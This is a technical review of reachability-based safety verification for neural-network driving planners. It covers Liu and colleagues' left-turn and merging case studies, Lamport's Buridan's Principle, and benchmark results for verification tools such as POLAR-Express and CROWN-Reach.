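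Their left turn involves three behaviours. The turning car's path overlaps the oncoming car's between 4.5 and 14 m, a stretch called the conflict area. The turning car proceeds if it can clear this area before the oncoming car arrives, and otherwise yields. If the traffic light, which runs through a fixed cycle, will turn red too soon, the car stops before the intersection. At t = 15 s, when the oncoming car occupies the conflict area, a yielding car must be below 4.5 m and a proceeding car must be beyond 14 m. Cruise control and emergency braking are simpler because all trajectories for each task end in much the same way, at a steady gap for cruise control and at a standstill for emergency braking.

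### The Lipschitz proposition

Liu and colleagues describe a well-designed planner as one whose reachable set separates into branches B₁, B₂, … during some control step. For some fixed distance ε > 0,

‖x − x′‖ > ε whenever x and x′ lie in different branches.

Their proposition is that a fully connected or convolutional network with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations cannot produce such branches if it is the whole planner. The proof is by contradiction:

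1. Suppose that the reachable set separates for the first time in step i.
2. The set before this step then contains two states, as close together as one likes, whose successors lie in different branches and are more than ε apart.
3. The vehicle model is Lipschitz continuous in the state, so it cannot create this gap alone. The planner must give the two states accelerations that differ by at least some fixed amount.
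4. As the two states move closer together, the difference in acceleration divided by the difference in state grows without limit, so the planner has no Lipschitz constant.
5. Every network of the listed kinds has a Lipschitz constant, which contradicts step 4.

Step 2 requires a starting set that is in one piece, which the proposition doesn't state. The printed proof also lets the time step shrink to zero. No car can move a fixed distance in a vanishing time, so a literal reading would rule out branches for every planner, including the one Liu and colleagues propose. The argument works if the time step stays at 0.5 s. Accelerations of −1 and 1 m/s² then produce speeds that differ by 1 m/s at the end of the step, however close together the two cars started.

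The proposition also is not about collisions. A connected set can lie entirely on one side of the unsafe region, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion from the proposition that the reachable set will cover that region holds only if some trajectories pass before the other car and some after it.

### The same conclusion from continuity

A simpler argument proves the collision directly. Let F(x₀) be the car's position at t = 15 s if it starts from x₀ at t = 6 s. A function is continuous if a small enough change in its input changes its output by as little as we like. The network and the car's motion over one control step are both continuous, so F, which chains 18 such steps, is continuous too.

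Suppose that the car yields from a starting state a, so its final position F(a) is below 4.5 m, and proceeds from another starting state b, so F(b) is above 14 m. The straight line from a to b stays inside the starting set because that set is a rectangle. Since F is continuous, some starting state on this line leads to a final position of exactly 9 m, which puts the car in the middle of the conflict area at the same time as the oncoming car. In general, a continuous function maps a connected set, meaning a set in one piece, to another connected set, so the argument needs no Lipschitz constant.

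In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport applied the same reasoning to a driver who stops at a railway crossing and then either drives across or waits for the train. If the driver arrives long before the train, he gets across, and if he arrives after it, he waits. Because the track has width, there is a range of arrival times in between for which the car is on the track when the train comes.

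Lamport also answers two proposals for avoiding this. One is to wait whenever the decision is unclear, but the driver must then decide whether it is unclear, which raises the same problem. The other is to rely on random disturbances, but these are as likely to push a car into the dangerous range as out of it. In a later note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport writes that the most common example may be a driver hesitating at a light that has just turned yellow, and suspects that such indecision causes serious accidents.

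### Planners that the argument does not cover

A planner that always yields is continuous and can be safe, because F(x₀) stays below 4.5 m for every starting state. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a planner may exist but reject it as inefficient. Safety therefore conflicts with the aim of going first when there is time. Lamport similarly notes that nobody would wait at the crossing for a train that is still an hour away.

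A single network can also be safe if the starting set has a gap. The network might yield from every state in one box and proceed from every state in another, with the dangerous states between them. A verifier could then certify both boxes, and the engineer would have to make sure the car never starts in the gap.

The fixed path also matters because it makes the turning car's position at any given time a single number, so the car cannot get from one side of the conflict area to the other without passing through it. Lamport contrasts the railway crossing with a car approaching a tree in the middle of a road. If the driver has room to stop, the car can slow down more the closer its course comes to the tree. Its possible positions at a given time then form a curve that bends around the tree, and no starting position leads to a crash, although the driver may sit in front of the tree for some time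 before choosing a side. If the driver may not slow down, some starting positions lead to a crash.

Finally, the proposition applies only if the network's output is used directly as the acceleration. ACAS Xu, for example, chooses the advisory with the lowest score, and that choice can change discontinuously even though the networks' scores are continuous.

### How thin the unsafe band can be

Liu and colleagues write that denser sampling will always find a collision for any other single network of these kinds. This is too strong, both because some planners always yield and because the range of dangerous starting states may be so narrow that samples rarely hit it.

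Suppose that two cars starting a distance d apart are at most M · d apart at t = 15 s. A start that ends at 4.5 m and one that ends at 14 m must then be at least 9.5/M metres apart, and somewhere between them lies an unbroken band of at least that width in which every start ends inside the conflict area. If M is 1,000, the band can be as thin as 9.5 mm, or about 1 cm. The table gives the minimum width for three values of M. (The arithmetic is this reference's own, and it assumes that only the starting position varies, over the 10 cm of the left-turn example.)

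| Magnification M | Growth per control step | Minimum width of the band | Expected hits in 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.29 | 9.5 cm | 9,500 |
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 9.5 mm | 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.15 | 0.0095 mm | 1 |

The growth per step is modest even in the last row, because the total compounds over 18 steps. Whether the band matters in practice depends on how often cars enter it. Lamport says nobody knows whether the corresponding accident at railway crossings happens once in an eon or once a year.

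If the closed loop magnifies differences 1,000 times, a cell that starts 1 mm long can spread over 1 m by t = 15 s, so a verifier would compute a large set even with exact bounds. Approximation error enlarges the set further, and in ReachNN the bound on this error grows with the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Two levels of networks

*Multi-Abstractive Neural Controller* (2023) describes the classical way to divide a planner, in which a discrete behaviour planner, often a hand-written list of states and transitions, passes its decisions to a motion planner. Liu and colleagues use neural networks at both levels. Their behaviour planner μ takes the state of the car and traffic as input, and a fixed rule m turns its output into one of N behaviours. Each behaviour has its own motion planner, κ₁ to κ_N, which computes the acceleration. The selected motion planner stays in control until the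 behaviour planner runs again, which can happen at regular intervals or after a significant change in the state.

All these networks are continuous, but the rule m is not. Suppose, for example, that μ outputs a single number and that m selects "proceed" if it is positive and "yield" otherwise. Outputs of 0.001 and −0.001 then select different motion planners. Two nearly identical states can therefore lead to opposite manoeuvres, and the reachable set can separate into branches on either side of the conflict area.

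This discrete choice removes the obstacle, and it doesn't require several networks, since a single network followed by a threshold could also switch between hard braking and acceleration. Separate motion planners help in another way, because each network has to represent only one manoeuvre and can be smoother. The sharp change moves to the behaviour planner, where a verifier needs much less precision because it only has to find which behaviours are possible. A loose bound does no harm as long as it doesn't add another behaviour to the list.

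Lamport would object that no physical device can make a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time. A computer largely avoids this problem because it works with stored bits, whose voltages lie in one of two separate ranges. But a circuit that converts a sensor's continuous signal to digital form can still get stuck between 0 and 1. In a well-designed circuit, the probability of this falls exponentially with the time allowed for the decision, so it can be made negligible. Liu and colleagues leave this possibility out of their closed-loop model.

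### Listing every possible behaviour

A verifier usually cannot follow one behaviour, because different states in the current set may lead to different choices. For each control step, Liu and colleagues therefore do the following:

1. Enclose the behaviour planner's output over the current set R with a Bernstein polynomial plus an error interval.
2. Compute the range of this enclosure.
3. List every behaviour that the rule m would select for some value in the range.
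4. For each listed behaviour, enclose its motion planner in the same way and compute where the car can go from any state in R.
5. Take the union of the results.

In the example with the threshold at zero, a range of [0.1, 0.4] means that only "proceed" is possible, while a range of [−0.2, 0.3] means that both behaviours are.

The result can contain extra states for two reasons. First, the enclosure in step 1 may be too wide, so the list includes a behaviour that the planner would not choose from any state in R. Second, step 4 follows each behaviour from all of R, although the planner may choose it in only a small part. Cutting R into cells reduces both errors, since most small cells have only one possible behaviour.

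Researchers had already used such lists for aircraft. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) studies a system with nine vertical advisories and nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. An advisory leaves the pilot some freedom. "Do not climb", for instance, allows any acceleration between −16.1 and −8.33 feet per second squared until the aircraft complies. A verifier therefore has to consider every advisory the network might give and every acceleration that advisory allows.

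This can take a lot of computation. In a similar analysis, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) divides the states into 3.65 million cells and uses Reluplex to check whether the network could give each of nine advisories in each cell, which takes 32.8 million queries. The analysis proves that no collision occurs if pilots stay within the assumed accelerations, but the proof fails if they may accelerate at up to half the acceleration of gravity. Liu and colleagues get the whole list for a cell at once by computing one range for the behaviour planner.

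The list does not have to contain every option. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) computes the possible advisories for the competition's version of this aircraft problem, which also has nine advisories. By the fourth step, only four were possible. According to the paper, CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR did not support this closed loop, in which the previous decision selects the next network.

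### Near a switching boundary, every behaviour must be safe

The states where the behaviour planner's choice changes form a switching boundary. Any cell that contains part of this boundary, however small the cell, has at least two behaviours on its list. Because the bound is loose, some cells on either side of the boundary also list more than one.

Suppose that μ rises by 2 per metre and crosses zero at the boundary, and that the error interval is ±0.1. With cells 30 cm wide, a verifier may have to consider both behaviours up to 35 cm from the boundary. With 2 cm cells, this distance falls to 7 cm. A smaller error interval would reduce it further, but never to zero.

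The proof can succeed only if both behaviours are safe from every state in this zone. For the left turn, this is possible early in the approach. A car at −60.35 m with a speed of 10.5 m/s at t = 6 s clears the conflict area in time if it holds its speed, as in the opening example. If it brakes steadily at 0.9 m/s², it is still almost 5 m short of the conflict area at 16 s, when the other car has left. A switching boundary through this state would therefore cause no difficulty.

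This overlap may disappear later. If the car holds its speed and then brakes at 0.9 m/s², it stays out of the conflict area only if it starts braking before about 6.5 s. If the yielding planner can brake at 3 m/s², the car can wait until about 10.4 s. After that, only "proceed" is safe, and a switching boundary there would make the planner unsafe or at least impossible to verify. Whether the two-level design works depends on how early the planner decides and how strongly its motion planners can brake and accelerate.

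*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) checks a similar condition without following sets forward in time. It calls an advisory "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it until the next decision and still avoid a collision by then following the strongest advisory available. To find these advisories, it considers the two most extreme ways a pilot could comply. A verifier then looks for states in which the network gives an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists. If there are none, every aircraft that starts in a safeable state avoids a collision. For a car, this would mean checking directly that each behaviour's part of the state space lies within the states from which that behaviour is safe.

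### The partition-and-union algorithm

The sets in these steps grow over time, so Liu and colleagues split them again at regular intervals. Their algorithm works with any tool that can compute reachable sets, and they use it for both single-network and two-level planners. It takes the starting set X₀, the unsafe set S and a goal set G of states in which the manoeuvre is complete. As it runs, the algorithm updates the current set I, from which the car continues, and the set R, which collects everything reached so far.

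1. Set I and R equal to X₀.
2. Repeat steps 3 to 6 as long as part of I lies outside G and R does not touch S.
3. Cut I into a grid of cells of size δ.
4. For each cell, run the tool for the next n control steps.
5. If the tool fails on a cell, cut the cell into a grid of size δ/2 and run the tool on each of the smaller cells.
6. Join the results for all cells, make the union the new current set I, and add it to R.
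7. At the end, return "safe" if R does not touch S, and "uncertain" if it does.

Step 5 fails when the tool runs out of memory, takes too long or loses too much accuracy to return a set.

With δ = 0.1 for both variables, the starting set from the hand calculation at the start of this reference fits into one cell. After one control step, the box measures 0.355 m by 1.01 m/s and needs 4 · 11 = 44 cells. As in the lane-keeping example, cutting the set again can stop an error from growing.

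Within a run of n steps, a tool such as POLAR keeps track of how position and speed are related, but the next round starts from new boxes, which lose that relation. A small n therefore loses this information often, but a large n lets errors grow for longer between cuts.

The union in step 6 must also stay a list of sets. Suppose the yielding branch lies between −5 and 0 m at 15 s and the proceeding branch between 30 and 35 m. Both are safe, but a single box around them would run from −5 to 35 m and include the whole conflict area.

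### Why an answer of "safe" is sound

The soundness proof shows that no real trajectory can leave the computed sets. The car starts in X₀. Suppose that at the beginning of some control step it is in a state x in the computed set. The enclosure of the behaviour planner contains the output μ(x), so the behaviour the car selects is on the list. The verifier follows this behaviour from every state in the set, including x, and therefore covers the car's motion during the step. The union contains this motion, so the car is also in the computed set at the beginning of the next step.

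Liu and colleagues argue this by contradiction, considering the first step at which the computed set would be wrong. The argument still holds when the set is divided into cells, because the cells together cover the whole set.

The proof assumes that the car selects its behaviour at every step. If the behaviour planner runs less often, the current state alone no longer determines which motion planner is in control. A car may have chosen to yield two steps ago and still be yielding, even though μ would now select "proceed" for every state in the current set. A verifier that considered only the behaviours μ would now select would miss this case. The verifier therefore has to store the active behaviour with each set and update it only when the behaviour planner runs.

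In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) study controllers that choose from a finite list of commands, where the previous command determines which network runs next, as in ACAS Xu. They define a state as the physical state together with the command currently in force. Their model also allows for computing time, because a command computed during one control period takes effect only in the next, whereas Liu and colleagues assume that the planner responds at once.

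### What the pseudocode leaves open

The pseudocode omits several details that a sound program needs. It has no step for continuing with δ/4 if the tool also fails on a smaller cell. Followed literally, it cuts the original cell at δ/2 again and repeats the same failure. It also doesn't specify that the results for the smaller cells replace the missing result for the original one, although the union in step 6 needs those results.

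A more serious ambiguity is that the pseudocode uses a single symbol for the tool's result. The collected set R must include every state during the n steps, or the car could pass through S undetected between two rounds. But the next round should start only from the states at the end of the n steps. If it started from all the states, the set I would always contain the original starting states and would never lie inside G. A sound implementation must therefore keep two sets for each cell, one for the whole run and one for its end.

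The pseudocode also has no limit on computing time, so it can run for ever if the tool keeps failing on some cell or if the over-approximation always leaves part of I outside the goal. For the left turn, one remedy is to define the goal by time, for example as every state with t ≥ 16 s. The manoeuvre then takes 20 control steps, or four rounds with n = 5. A "safe" result covers only the time until the algorithm stops, although Liu and colleagues define the problem as requiring safety at all later times. The difference does not matter if the car can remain safely in the goal set.

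The algorithm splits a cell only when the tool fails on it. If the tool returns a set that is too large and touches S, the algorithm stops with "uncertain", even if a finer grid would have proved the planner safe. ReluVal would split the cell at this point, but a user of this algorithm has to notice the problem, choose a smaller δ and start again.

### Choosing a behaviour more than once

A car may reconsider its decision as it learns more about the traffic. Liu and colleagues assume that the predicted time window of the oncoming car only narrows as the two cars approach each other. A trajectory that avoids the original window then also avoids every later one, so the car could keep its first decision. Deciding again can improve efficiency, since a narrower window may allow a car that had planned to yield to proceed instead.

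Each new decision can also create a danger that neither behaviour has on its own. Suppose the same car, starting at −60.35 m, brakes at 0.9 m/s² for three seconds. It is then at −32.9 m with a speed of 7.8 m/s. If it switches to a "proceed" planner that holds this speed, it is in the conflict area from about 13.8 to 15.0 s and can collide with the other car. To leave the area by 14 s, it would have to accelerate at more than 0.63 m/s². The verifier must therefore check both behaviours again at every decision, starting from the states that earlier decisions produced.

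With three behaviours, k decisions give up to 3ᵏ cases. If the behaviour planner runs at every control step from 6 to 16 s, it makes 20 decisions, which give up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, cases. The real number is smaller if most cells list only one behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that more frequent decisions let the car adapt sooner but enlarge the reachable set and make verification harder.

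Merging sets avoids this exponential growth. When the behaviour planner runs, its choice depends only on the current state, so the verifier does not need to track how the car got there. Sequences that lead to the same part of the state space can share grid cells, so the number of cells depends on the size of the region covered instead of the number of sequences. If the car's possible positions at some time span 60 m and its speeds 10 m/s, a grid with δ = 0.1 has at most 600 · 100 = 60,000 cells. With three behaviours, that step requires computing at most 180,000 sets, which is still a large number for only two uncertain variables.

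## The left-turn and merging case studies of 2022

Liu and colleagues tested their two-level planner on two scenes, the left turn and a car merging onto a highway next to a truck. They also trained a single-network planner for each scene. Every network has two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each and a tanh output. The single network for the left turn has five inputs and one output, so it has 181 learned parameters. The two-level planner for this scene has four networks of about that size: one behaviour planner and three motion planners.

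All the networks learned from the same trajectories, which Liu and colleagues generated from norms of human driving. The control step is 0.5 s for both the left turn and merging.

For the verification, they built the partition-and-union algorithm on ReachNN and POLAR. Their wording suggests that they used ReachNN for the single networks and POLAR for the two-level planners. If so, some of the difference between the computed sets may come from the tools. The choice of tool does not affect simulated collisions, but it could matter for merging, where the analysis of the single network stopped early.

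### A single network in the left turn

The left-turn model has five state variables: the turning car's position p and speed v, the start τ₁ and end τ₂ of the oncoming car's predicted time window, and the clock t. They change as follows:

dp/dt = v, dv/dt = a, dτ₁/dt = f₁ ≥ 0, dτ₂/dt = f₂ ≤ 0, dt/dt = 1

Here a is the acceleration that the network outputs, and f₁ and f₂ describe how the prediction narrows. The traffic light needs no variable because it follows a fixed cycle, so the clock determines its colour. The unsafe set covers only the conflict area during the other car's window, so a planner that ran a red light could still pass verification.

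For the single network, Liu and colleagues fixed the window at 14 to 16 s and used the starting set from the opening example, which spans 10 cm in position and 0.01 m/s in speed. The computed reachable set was a single piece and overlapped the unsafe set. Simulating a million starts instead of a hundred then revealed the collisions mentioned at the start of this report.

The first hundred runs apparently contained no collision. If 3% of starts led to a collision, a hundred random runs would contain none only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably below 3%. In that case, if only the position varied, the starts that lead to a collision would form a band less than 3 mm wide. The closed loop would have to magnify that band more than 3,000 times to spread it over the whole 9.5 m conflict area by t = 15 s.

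The collisions were also avoidable, since a car that holds its speed clears the conflict area in time. The network collides because it learned from examples of both yielding and proceeding, and some of the manoeuvres between the two end in the conflict area.

### Three branches from the two-level planner

Liu and colleagues report two left-turn runs with the two-level planner. In all three runs in the table, the car starts at t = 6 s with a speed between 10.5 and 10.51 m/s.

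| Planner | Starting position (m) | Other car's window (s) | Choices of behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −60.4 to −60.3 | 14 to 16 | none | unsafe |
| Two-level | −64.35 to −64.05 | 14 to 16 | one | safe |
| Two-level | −60.0 to −59.7 | 13 to 21, narrowing to 20 to 21 | several | safe |

In the run with the fixed window, the behaviour planner makes one choice at the start and the car keeps to it. The enclosure of the planner's output is wide enough to include all three behaviours (stop, yield and proceed), so the verifier has to compute a reachable set for each. Between 10 and 16 s the three sets do not overlap, and none of them touches the unsafe set.

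This proof depends very little on the behaviour planner. If the verifier followed each behaviour from the whole starting set, as the description suggests, it proved that all three motion planners are safe from every state in that set. The result would then hold even if the car chose its behaviour at random. The proof meets the condition that every behaviour must be safe near a switching boundary, but in a place where the choice is easy. A car at −64.35 m can hold 10.5 m/s and leave the conflict area at about 13.5 s, or it can brake with plenty of room.

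The two planners also started from different places, with the two-level planner almost 4 m farther back. This may be justified, because Liu and colleagues chose both starting sets to cover yielding as well as proceeding, and separately trained planners can switch between the two at different positions. A direct comparison would have taken little extra work, but they don't report running the two-level planner on the set where the single network failed, or searching for collisions of the single network on the other set.

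### Updating the prediction every second

In the third run, the turning car revises its prediction as the two cars approach each other. It first predicts a window of 13 to 21 s for the other car. The start of the window moves to 15 s at t = 7 s, 17 s at t = 8 s, 19 s at t = 9 s and 20 s at t = 10 s, while the end stays at 21 s. The behaviour planner runs several times, so the car can change its decision.

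In the first prediction, the window opens at 13 s, and a car that holds 10.5 m/s from −60 m leaves the conflict area just too late, at 13.05 s. One second later, the prediction has the window opening at 15 s, so the same car would leave almost two seconds before it opens.

The verifier found no overlap between the reachable set and the unsafe set, but the reachable set was much larger than with a fixed window because it included trajectories that switch between motion planners. Liu and colleagues don't give its size. If the behaviour planner ran once for each of the five windows, there could be 3⁵ = 243 sequences of behaviours at most.

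The traffic in this run becomes less demanding over time. Each of the first four windows is replaced before it opens, so the car can enter the unsafe set only during the final one, from 20 to 21 s. If the car brakes at 1 m/s² until t = 10 s and then proceeds from −26 m at a steady 6.5 m/s, it leaves the conflict area at about 16.2 s, nearly four seconds before that window opens. With a fixed window of 14 to 16 s, such a late change from yielding to proceeding could have led to a collision.

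The run also covers only one sequence of predictions, in which the window narrows by set amounts at set times. On the road, the prediction might stay at 13 to 21 s until t = 9 s and then narrow all at once, in which case this proof would not apply. A verifier could get a stronger result from the same model by letting f₁ and f₂ take any value within given limits. The reachable set would then cover every sequence of predictions within those limits, but it would grow faster.

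### Merging ahead of a truck or behind it

The merging model has four state variables, the positions and speeds of the car and the truck along the road. It leaves out sideways motion. The car starts at position 0 with a speed of exactly 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the ramp ends at 150 m. The truck starts between 23.5 and 24.5 m behind the car and keeps a constant speed between 24.5 and 25.5 m/s.

Unlike in the left turn, the unsafe set is not fixed in advance. The car may merge on a stretch of the ramp if it is always more than 19.75 m from the truck there, either ahead or behind. For a stretch from p_min to p_max, the unsafe set is

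S = { x : |car's position − truck's position| ≤ 19.75 and p_min ≤ car's position ≤ p_max }.

The planner passes if there is some stretch within the 150 m for which the reachable set misses S.

Here the two-level planner chooses once, at the start, between two motion planners, one for yielding and one for proceeding. The reachable set separates into two branches, and Liu and colleagues found a stretch from 80 to 110 m between them. On this stretch, the car is more than 19.75 m from the truck, wherever the truck starts within the given ranges.

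With the single network, the approximation error grew until the analysis stopped. The published reachable set ends where the truck reaches 40 m, after about 2.5 s, or five control steps. A car that held its speed would be at about 64 m by then, so the analysis would have ended before the car reached the stretch that worked for the other planner.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the single network is unsafe because they couldn't find a suitable stretch. Under their own algorithm's rules, the result should be "uncertain". To prove the planner unsafe, they would need a trajectory that comes too close to the truck for every possible stretch, and they don't give one. The evidence against the single network is therefore weaker for merging than for the left turn, where simulations produced collisions.

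Merging is also easy from this starting set. The gap is at least 23.5 m at the beginning, which is enough to merge. If the car holds 25 m/s, it reaches the end of the ramp after 6 s, and the fastest truck gains only 3 m in that time. The gap never falls below 20.5 m, so a planner that always outputs an acceleration of zero would meet the gap requirement along the whole ramp.

Yielding is much harder. For the car to be 19.75 m behind the truck at the 80 m mark, the truck has to gain more than 43 m on it. Even with the truck as close and as fast as the starting set allows, the car would have to brake at about 3.5 m/s² all the way, and it would reach the mark at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. A driver already 24 m ahead of a truck would be unlikely to choose this, and it would be dangerous if another vehicle followed the truck. The experiment shows that the method can verify two very different manoeuvres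 from one starting set, but not that a car starting there would need both.

It is sound to choose the stretch after computing the reachable set, because the trajectories in the model don't depend on where the car plans to change lanes. Any stretch where the reachable set avoids the unsafe states is valid. However, the stretch from 80 to 110 m applies to this particular starting set. A car that entered the ramp with a different gap might need another stretch, and a real planner would have to know which one to use before changing lanes.

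The stretch is also only 30 m long, which the car covers in 1.2 s at 25 m/s, and the result does not apply to the gap after 110 m. A complete proof would have to include the sideways movement and show that the car keeps its distance once it is on the highway.

### How much of the road these runs cover

The starting sets for the two-level planner in the left turn are 0.3 m long and 0.01 m/s wide. Suppose that an engineer wanted to cover all positions within 50 m and all speeds within 5 m/s with boxes of this size. That takes 167 boxes along the position axis and 500 along the speed axis, or

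167 · 500 = 83,500 boxes.

The whole set would take about 23 hours on one processor core if each box took a second, and 58 days if each took a minute. The boxes are independent, so many cores could share the work. Liu and colleagues give no running times, so it is unclear which estimate is closer.

These 83,500 boxes would cover only one time window and one starting time. The other three variables had exact values at the start of each run, and adding runs with other exact values would never cover a continuous range. If the start and end of the window could each vary by 5 s, and the verifier used boxes 0.1 s wide, there would be 50 · 50 = 2,500 combinations and up to 209 million boxes.

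The method might well handle larger boxes than those demonstrated, but the paper doesn't report the largest set on which it succeeded. The starting set in the merging run was much larger, spanning 1 m in the truck's position and 1 m/s in its speed. The rapid growth with each added uncertain variable is inherent in the method, as it is in any uniform grid. *Safety-driven Interactive Planning for Neural Network-based Lane Changing* (2022), from the same group, acknowledges that verification techniques are hard to scale to complex scenarios and often give conservative results.

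The paper also leaves out the cell size δ and the number of steps n between unions, and it doesn't compare runs with and without partitioning. Readers can't tell how much the partition contributed. The separate, smoother motion planners could account for much of the success, and the starting sets are so small that POLAR might have worked without splitting them. A few more runs of the same tool on both planners, with and without partition and union, could settle this.

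It would also be useful to test a larger single network, because the two-level planner for the left turn has four times as many neurons. A larger network would still be continuous, but testing one might show whether the merging analysis failed because of the single-network design or because this particular network was hard to bound.

### What the model takes for granted

The proof depends on assumptions about traffic that more computing time would not remove. In the left turn, it holds only if the other car stays within its predicted window. A turning car that proceeds from −64.35 m at a steady 10.5 m/s leaves the conflict area about half a second before that window begins. If the other car drove about 7% faster than predicted over the eight seconds before its window, it would arrive while the turning car was still there.

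The merging result depends just as much on the truck's constant speed. If the car again holds 25 m/s, the worst-case gap at the 110 m mark is 21.3 m, only 1.55 m more than required. A truck accelerating steadily at 0.16 m/s² would eliminate this margin by the time the car reached the mark. The verified "proceed" planner may leave a larger gap by accelerating, but the proof doesn't cover a truck that changes speed.

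A verifier can weaken such assumptions by letting the other driver's acceleration take any value in a given range. The method can handle this, but the planner may no longer be able to pass. Suppose the oncoming car is 100 m from the conflict area and moving at 12.5 m/s, so it should arrive in 8 s. If it may accelerate at 2 m/s², it can arrive in about 5.5 s. If it may also brake at 2 m/s², it can stop after 39 m and never arrive. A window that covers all these cases starts at about 5.5 s and never ends, so the turning car must wait until it has a better prediction.

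The model also assumes that the car follows its path exactly, produces the acceleration the network outputs and has exact measurements of its own position and speed. The starting box allows for some uncertainty about the initial state, but the 0.01 m/s it allows for speed is only 0.036 km/h. After that, the planner receives the exact state at every step. These assumptions, like those about traffic, can be relaxed by adding error ranges to the model, and later work does this for perception. Each range enlarges the reachable set, so a planner with small margins may fail verification even if the verifier's bounds are exact.

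Messages between vehicles could replace some of the guesswork about other drivers. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) use such messages for lane changes in *Connectivity Enhanced Safe Neural Network Planner for Lane Changing in Mixed Traffic*. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2023) consider unreliable communication in *A Safety-Guaranteed Framework for Neural-Network-Based Planners in Connected Vehicles under Communication Disturbance*. Liu, Luo and colleagues review this work in *Waving the Double-Edged Sword*. They point out that the lane-changing planner assumes perfect communication, while the planner that allows for delayed and lost messages has to be overly conservative to remain safe.

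## Faster tools and the systems they can handle, 2023–2026

Covering a useful range of positions and speeds in the left turn would take about 83,500 small boxes, even with only one prediction for the oncoming car. Tools that run faster or handle larger boxes make this more practical. Those released since 2023 have improved in both ways, although their developers still compare them mostly on small networks.

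### POLAR-Express

Wang and colleagues built POLAR-Express from POLAR, which passes Taylor models through a network layer by layer. Among other changes, POLAR-Express uses an exact error bound for ReLUs, which is at most half as wide as the sampled bound from POLAR's general method. On a system with three state variables, POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds, compared with 7.1 for POLAR, and computed a tighter reachable set.

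The other change is that separate processor threads compute the Taylor models of a layer's neurons at the same time, which is possible because each neuron depends only on the layer before. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, using 12 threads reduced the time spent on the network from 809 to 317 seconds. Enclosing the quadrotor's motion still took about 200 seconds, so the total time fell by about half. On some small networks, managing the threads took longer than the calculation.

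Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools. The table shows the results for three of the larger systems: a cruise control with a tanh network, a rotating body whose orientation the network controls (attitude control), and the quadrotor.

| Tool | Cruise control | Attitude control | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 2.8 s | 8.6 s | 529 s |
| CORA | 3.7 s | 1.9 s | unsound result |
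| RINO | 10 s | 121 s | crashed |
| JuliaReach | unknown | 20 s | unknown |
| Verisig 2.0 | 1,980 s | unknown | failed in step 1 |
| NNV | unknown | unknown | failed after step 1 |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | unknown | unknown | failed after step 3 |

CORA's result for the quadrotor was unsound because its computed sets did not contain all the simulated trajectories. JuliaReach took 17 to 21 seconds on most of the smaller problems, even though they were different, because it spent most of that time allocating memory. Wang and colleagues chose the settings for every tool themselves, so the developers of the other tools might have got better results.

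The method in the last row of the table combines a strong network verifier with a strong tool for vehicle motion, but passes only an interval from one to the other. It proved none of the properties in the comparison, and on cruise control it ran for half an hour before returning "unknown".

### CROWN-Reach keeps the link between the two

CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, uses nearly the same two components but passes on linear functions instead of intervals. Sasaki and colleagues describe its main parts, which work together as follows:

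1. Write the current state as a Taylor model in the starting state.
2. Use CROWN to bound the network's output between two linear functions of the current state.
3. Combine these functions with the Taylor model, so that the control input also depends on the starting state.
4. Use Flow* to enclose the vehicle's motion until the next network output, and repeat.
5. If the final set is too large, cut the starting set into cells and process them in parallel.

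CROWN-Reach can compute the network bounds on a GPU, while it runs the Taylor models on CPU threads. It also runs simulations from random initial states to look for violations.

Linear functions can capture how the control input depends on the state, but they cannot follow a curve. Two parallel lines around a ReLU on [−1, 1] must be at least 0.5 apart, twice the width of POLAR-Express's degree-2 enclosure. CROWN-Reach makes up for this with speed, since it can bound many small cells in the time a polynomial method would take to bound a few large ones.

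### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The yearly competition has run all its tools on the same server since 2023, which makes their running times easier to compare. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV and a newcomer, immrax. The organisers reused the same 12 problems in 2026, and all of these tools except NNV took part.

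Three of the problems involve wheeled vehicles: cruise control, a car that steers to a target, and a robot that drives around an obstacle. Two involve aeroplanes, one a quadrotor, one a docking spacecraft, and one attitude control. In the other four, a network steadies a mechanical system, such as a pendulum or a cart on a spring (called TORA). Several problems have more than one network or starting condition.

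The table gives times from the 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues. Where a tool had to split the starting set, the number of cells is in brackets. A dash means no result.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Car steering to a target | 4 | 8.0 s | 11 s | 7.1 s (21) | – |
| TORA, ReLU network | 4 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12) | 66 s (240) | – |
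| Double pendulum, first network | 4 | unknown | 67 s (225) | 825 s (72) | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024) | unknown | – |
| Robot, standard training | 4 | 412 s (split repeatedly) | 135 s (640) | not verified | – |
| Robot, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s (25) | 7.6 s | 33 s (225) |
| Docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 227 s, smaller set | unknown | – | – |

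CROWN-Reach proved 14 problem instances, as many as CORA, and falsified seven. JuliaReach proved 11 and falsified four. The fastest tool varied by instance. CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but it did not settle the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach proved in about a minute.

The set of solved instances hardly changed from 2025 to 2026. JuliaReach sped up the most, cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes and on the TORA problem from 232 to 66 seconds, mainly because its software libraries for Taylor models were rewritten. Sasaki and colleagues also note that none of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers, and they call for harder problems.

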